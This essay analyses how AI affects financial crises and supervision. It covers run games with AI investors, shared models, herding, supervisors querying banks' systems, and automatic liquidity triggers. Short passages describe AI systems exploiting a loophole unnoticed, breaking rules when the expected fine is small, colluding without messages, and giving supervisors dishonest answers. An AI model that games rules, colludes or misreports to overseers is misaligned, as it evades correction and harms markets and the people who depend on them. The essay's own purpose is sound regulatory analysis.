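Sealed forecasts can show whether old patterns last into a crisis, but they can't test the Lucas critique, because nobody would react to them. To test it, the authority would have to intervene. It could randomly assign similar bonds to no fee, a flat fee on sales, or a fee that varies with the forecast but has the same average as the flat fee. It would also announce the policy in advance for half of the bonds in each group.

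If Clayton and Coppola are right, the forecast-based fee should reduce losses more than the flat fee, even though the average fee is the same. If the sceptics are right, much of that advantage should disappear for the bonds in the announced half, as investors change what they hold and the forecasts get worse. The regulator could use the bonds with no fee to measure the effect of the fee itself, and so gain some of the causal knowledge that the theory assumes.

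The trial would have its own problems. A fund that avoids the fee on one bond may sell one from the comparison group instead, so the authority might have to assign whole markets rather than single bonds, which would leave far fewer cases to compare. Investors might also object to paying different fees on similar bonds. And the effects of a small fee in a mild panic may be a poor guide to those of a large fee in a severe crisis.

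Simulations could help with severe crises if the banks in them, unlike those of Detering and colleagues, learned to expect a rescue. A central bank that already collects data on holdings could start the sealed forecasts before the next crisis, because they need no new powers and put no bank at risk.

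## What happens when supervisors' and banks' systems respond to each other?

When a supervisor and a bank both use AI, the supervisor still has to steer the bank, and each also has to steer its own AI. Danielsson and Uthemann's *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025, first version 2024) calls this a principal-agent-AI problem.

Suppose a bank's treasurer uses a learning system to raise money as cheaply as possible while meeting the net stable funding ratio. The system finds a kind of deposit that counts as stable under the rules, although customers can withdraw it in seconds. The supervisor can fine the bank, and the bank can cut the treasurer's bonus, but nobody at the bank chose the loophole or noticed it. Danielsson's VoxEU column *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* argues that supervisors' usual tools work poorly here, because fines and lost bonuses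 don't deter an algorithm.

Fines give a bank's managers a reason to retrain the system, and the managers could include fines in its objective. But the system would then weigh the expected fine against the gain from breaking a rule. If breaking a rule earns €2m and carries a 1% chance of a €50m fine, the expected fine is only €0.5m, so the system will break the rule. A treasurer with the same figures might refuse, out of conscience or fear for their career.

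Misconduct may also leave less evidence. In her 1 October speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026), ECB president Christine Lagarde cited research in which trading programs learned to collude in a simulated market without communicating, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). An investigator who suspected human traders of colluding would look for messages between them, but these programs sent none.

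### When AI reads what AI wrote

Machado feared that real risks would stay hidden if supervisors' AI reviewed reports that banks' AI had written. Suppose a bank's software drafts its yearly report on property lending, and the staff keep the wording that led to the fewest follow-up questions. The supervisor's software will then summarise a more reassuring report each year, even if the loans are getting worse.

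Sampling raw data is probably the best of Machado's countermeasures, because good writing can't change the result. Suppose a bank reports that 2% of its property loans are in arrears when the true figure is 6%. A supervisor who checked 200 random loans, and questioned the bank if eight or more were in arrears, would catch this bank about 92% of the time and wrongly question an honest one about 5% of the time. Independent indicators work if the bank can't influence them, as with property prices. Questioning anything that looks too neat, which Machado also advised, is a weaker check because software can write an untidy report as easily as a tidy one.

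### How much firms let AI decide

AI is now common at large euro area banks, but Lagarde said that most uses involve limited autonomy (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*). In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech in June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

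The ECB's November review of financial stability included Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. The study found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). As a sign of growing autonomy, the study cites a rise in the share of task-oriented conversations with the chatbot Claude that automated the work, from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. The figure covers all kinds of users, so it is weak evidence about finance.

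A run started by autonomous systems is therefore mostly a future danger. But the 5% is a share of firms rather than of money, and it doesn't include managers who nearly always follow an AI's advice.

### A run between two banks

Two banks each lend to the same hedge fund overnight and decide every morning whether to renew the loan (stay) or ask for the money back (run). The fund can repay one bank immediately, or both if it sells everything, but it can't keep operating without both loans. The payoffs below are in millions of euros.

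| | Bank B stays | Bank B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A stays** | A: +2, B: +2 | A: −10, B: 0 |
| **Bank A runs** | A: 0, B: −10 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If each bank expects the other to stay, both stay and make money, but if each expects the other to run, both run and a fund that could have survived fails. Bank A should stay only if it thinks the chance that Bank B will stay is above 10/12, or about 83%. A small doubt about whether the other bank will stay is therefore enough to start a run, even if both banks know that the fund's investments are sound.

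People can sometimes stop a rush to withdraw by negotiating. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the main creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, and they agreed to put in new money. Reaching that agreement took days, and systems that withdrew within seconds would not have left time for it.

Danielsson and Uthemann's game has the same structure but a very large number of investors, some human and some AI. The financial system has a strength θ, the share of investors whose departure would cause a crisis. Running pays 0. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. In the example, c is 10 and b is 12. Each investor has only a noisy private estimate of θ and runs if that estimate is low enough.

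An investor who is exactly on the borderline has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, and staying is worthwhile only if θ × b is more than c. So a crisis happens whenever θ is below

θ* = c / b

Speed comes in through people who try to leave too late. Suppose a human investor who runs gets out with probability p, while an AI always gets out. If µ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes

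θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − µ) × p + µ]

With c = 10, b = 12 and p = 60%, replacing people with AI has a large effect.

| AI share of investors | A crisis happens if θ is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 83% |

Slow investors make the system safer, because the money they fail to withdraw still supports it. A system with θ at 60% would survive if all investors were human but collapse if half were AI.

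Better information doesn't move the threshold, but it makes investors switch at nearly the same point. Fewer of them run needlessly just above the threshold, but almost all of them run just below it, which makes the crisis more complete. This is partly why Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make markets calmer on most days but more unstable on the worst days.

Similarity matters because AI systems often learn from the same data. If shared information is precise enough compared with each investor's private information, the single threshold disappears, and both "everyone stays" and "everyone runs" can be self-fulfilling, as with the two banks. Better private information works against this, so two of the effects Danielsson and Uthemann attribute to AI partly offset each other.

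The game does not model time, so the prediction that crises will take minutes instead of days comes from other evidence, such as the 2010 "flash crash" in American shares. The game is also not specific to AI. A phone app that let depositors withdraw their money faster would raise p and have much the same effect.

### The same model on both sides

Sharing a model can sometimes reduce risk. Suppose each of the two banks uses a system that wrongly decides to run in 10% of market shocks, and a run by either bank makes the fund fail. If their mistakes are independent, the fund fails in 19% of shocks. If they use the same system, they make the same mistakes at the same time, and the fund fails in only 10%.

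The result reverses when the fund can survive a few mistakes. If it has ten lenders and fails only when four or more leave, independent mistakes would bring it down in 1.3% of shocks, but a shared system would still bring it down in 10%. Most financial systems are probably closer to this case, because they can cope with losing some lenders but not most of them at once.

A supervisor's check on a bank loses much of its value if both use the same model. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's loans have a hidden problem, and the bank's system catches 90% of them. A supervisor's system that was equally good but made independent mistakes would find 90 of the remaining 100. The same model would probably miss all 100 again, and the supervisor might take the agreement as confirmation that those loans are sound.

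If supervisors and banks share a supplier, they can also lose their tools on the same day. In June 2026 an American export-control order led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access to them, and The Brussels Times reports that this cut Europe off abruptly. But the ECB noted in November that large outside providers often have privileged access to the best AI models for cyber defence, so relying on them can make banks more resilient, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of major cyber incidents at euro area banks since the start of 2025 had begun at outside providers.

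In a VoxEU column, Danielsson and Uthemann want firms to record the AI systems they use for critical functions in a registry, and authorities to track which suppliers these come from. A supervisor could use such a list to choose a different model for its own checks. But they also expect most authorities to get their AI through partnerships with private companies, and they recommend training shared models through federated learning. This would help authorities keep up with banks, though it would also make everyone's models more alike.

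### A model of AI herding

Meng and Chen (2026), in a paper that shares the title *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* with the one that introduced BoB, model how much AI trading could add to losses in a crash. Their theory depends on the quantity

r = φ × ρ × β / λ′

where φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly their predictions feed back into what they predict, and λ′ is how far orders move prices. Losses in a crash are multiplied by 1 / (1 − r). If β is zero, similar signals make prices more volatile but don't amplify the losses. In Danielsson and Uthemann's game, by contrast, similarity is dangerous without any such feedback.

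Meng and Chen also show that a gradual rise in the pressure to keep up with competitors can suddenly tip the market into nearly everyone using AI. Because people who rely on AI lose their own skills, returning the pressure to its earlier level would not restore the old mix of users and non-users. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations. One step is also hard to accept, because feedback through prices ought to be stronger when orders move prices further, but in the formula r gets larger when λ′ gets smaller.

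In a separate calibration, Meng and Chen used the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024 and put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. These values give an r of 0.15 to 0.35, so a crash that would otherwise have cost €10bn would cost €11.8bn to €15.4bn.

The least convincing number is φ. Meng and Chen infer it from how similar the managers' holdings have become, which could have other causes, such as the growth of index investing. If φ were 0.05, like the share of asset managers in the survey that Lagarde cited, and all else stayed the same, AI would add only about 1% to 3% to the losses. The right figure may be higher than 0.05, since people also trade on AI's advice. The estimate of β is also uncertain, because Meng and Chen base it on how long prices stay away from fundamental value, without isolating the effect of AI predictions.

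The researchers found some support for herding. The spread of returns among human-driven investors was 41% wider in stressed periods than in calm ones. Among AI-driven investors it was only 8% wider, which was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that AI investors make the same mistakes in good times and bad. The researchers acknowledge that quarterly data with few crises make this a weak test.

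### Letting the authority's system question the banks' systems

Danielsson and Uthemann propose connecting the authority's system directly to those of banks and other firms, an idea they first put forward in *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability* (VoxEU, 2024). The authority's system would query each firm's system about how it would respond to a shock or a planned intervention. It would then add up the responses, calculate their effect on market prices, and repeat the query with the new prices until the responses stopped changing.

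The Bank of England has done something similar with people. In November 2023 it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a hypothetical ten-day shock to interest rates and risky assets. It then ran a second round based on their answers, and published the results a year after the start. The Bank of England (2024) describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world. According to Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress*, banks would have cut back their repo lending, and some other firms would not have received all the repo financing they expected, which no firm could have discovered from its own plans. A second exercise, on private markets, began in December 2025 and also has two rounds, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private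 markets* (2025).

Two rounds may be too few when a market is fragile. Suppose a shock lowers bond prices by 4%, and every £1bn of sales lowers them by another 0.1 percentage points. For each percentage point that prices fall, firms sell £5bn in a sturdy market and £9bn in a fragile one.

| Estimated fall in prices | Sturdy market | Fragile market |
|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 4% | 4% |
| After one round | 6% | 7.6% |
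| After two rounds | 7% | 10.8% |
| Once the answers stop changing | 8% | 40% |

After two rounds, the fragile market looks about one and a half times as bad as the sturdy one, when it is five times as bad. Getting within a percentage point of the correct figure would take about 35 rounds. Linked systems could run that many in an afternoon, and this speed is the best argument for the proposal.

The answers might not be honest, though. A bank that wants to avoid a higher liquidity requirement has a reason to connect a system that always predicts it would sell little, and one that hopes for central bank support has a reason to overstate how much it would sell. The authority could compare the answers with what each firm did in later market falls, or insist on questioning an exact copy of the system that makes the trades. Even an honest answer may be wrong if the bank's managers would take over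 in a crisis. The Bank of England did not have this last problem, because it asked the firms whose staff would make the decisions.

Asking a question also reveals information. If the authority asks every system what it would do if a particular bank failed, some may take the question as a sign that the bank is in trouble and stop lending to it. A sound bank could lose its funding this way. Reporting the combined answers back to all the systems also creates the kind of shared information that makes self-fulfilling runs possible in Danielsson and Uthemann's game. The authority could reduce both dangers by asking mostly in calm periods, mixing real concerns with invented ones, and telling each system only the new prices.

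### Releasing liquidity automatically

Central banks usually decide during a crisis whether to lend and on what terms. Danielsson and Uthemann think this will be too slow if AI speeds up runs. They would have the central bank commit beforehand by publishing a trigger, such as a certain fall in prices, and the terms of its support. Software would monitor the market and release the money as soon as prices reached the trigger.

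In the two-bank example, suppose the central bank promises enough support that a bank that stays alone loses €3m instead of €10m. Each bank will then stay if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to stay, rather than 83%. If the promise removes the loss completely, staying is best whatever the other bank does, and the central bank may never have to pay. Deposit insurance prevents runs in the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann add that banks' systems would have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if prices fall below the trigger. But nothing would stop the systems from selling until prices were just above it.

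A published trigger encourages banks to take more risk beforehand, and it also lets them profit by setting it off deliberately. Suppose the central bank will buy a bond at 90 once its price falls to 90. A bank that owns £1bn of these bonds at face value, and thinks they are really worth 85, can sell a few to push the price down from 91 and then sell the rest to the central bank. It gains almost £50m. Someone could also set off the purchases by spreading false rumours.

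The cost of a false trigger depends mostly on whether the central bank lends or buys. If it lends £20bn for a week at half a percentage point below the market rate, against good collateral, the mistake costs about £1.9m. If it spends £20bn buying bonds at 90 after a justified fall in price, and they are worth only 85, it loses £1.1bn. Software that uses only price data can't distinguish a panic from a justified fall. Releasing the money could also alarm investors who hadn't realised anything was wrong.

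Breeden raises the possibility of a market-wide "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate what makes AI agents herd. A halt requires no public money, but one triggered by mistake would stop firms from selling assets to make payments. Danielsson and Uthemann suspect that AI traders would learn to anticipate halts and move to other markets. Even so, a short halt could give officials time to decide whether to buy bonds, with software limited to small, fully secured overnight loans in the meantime.
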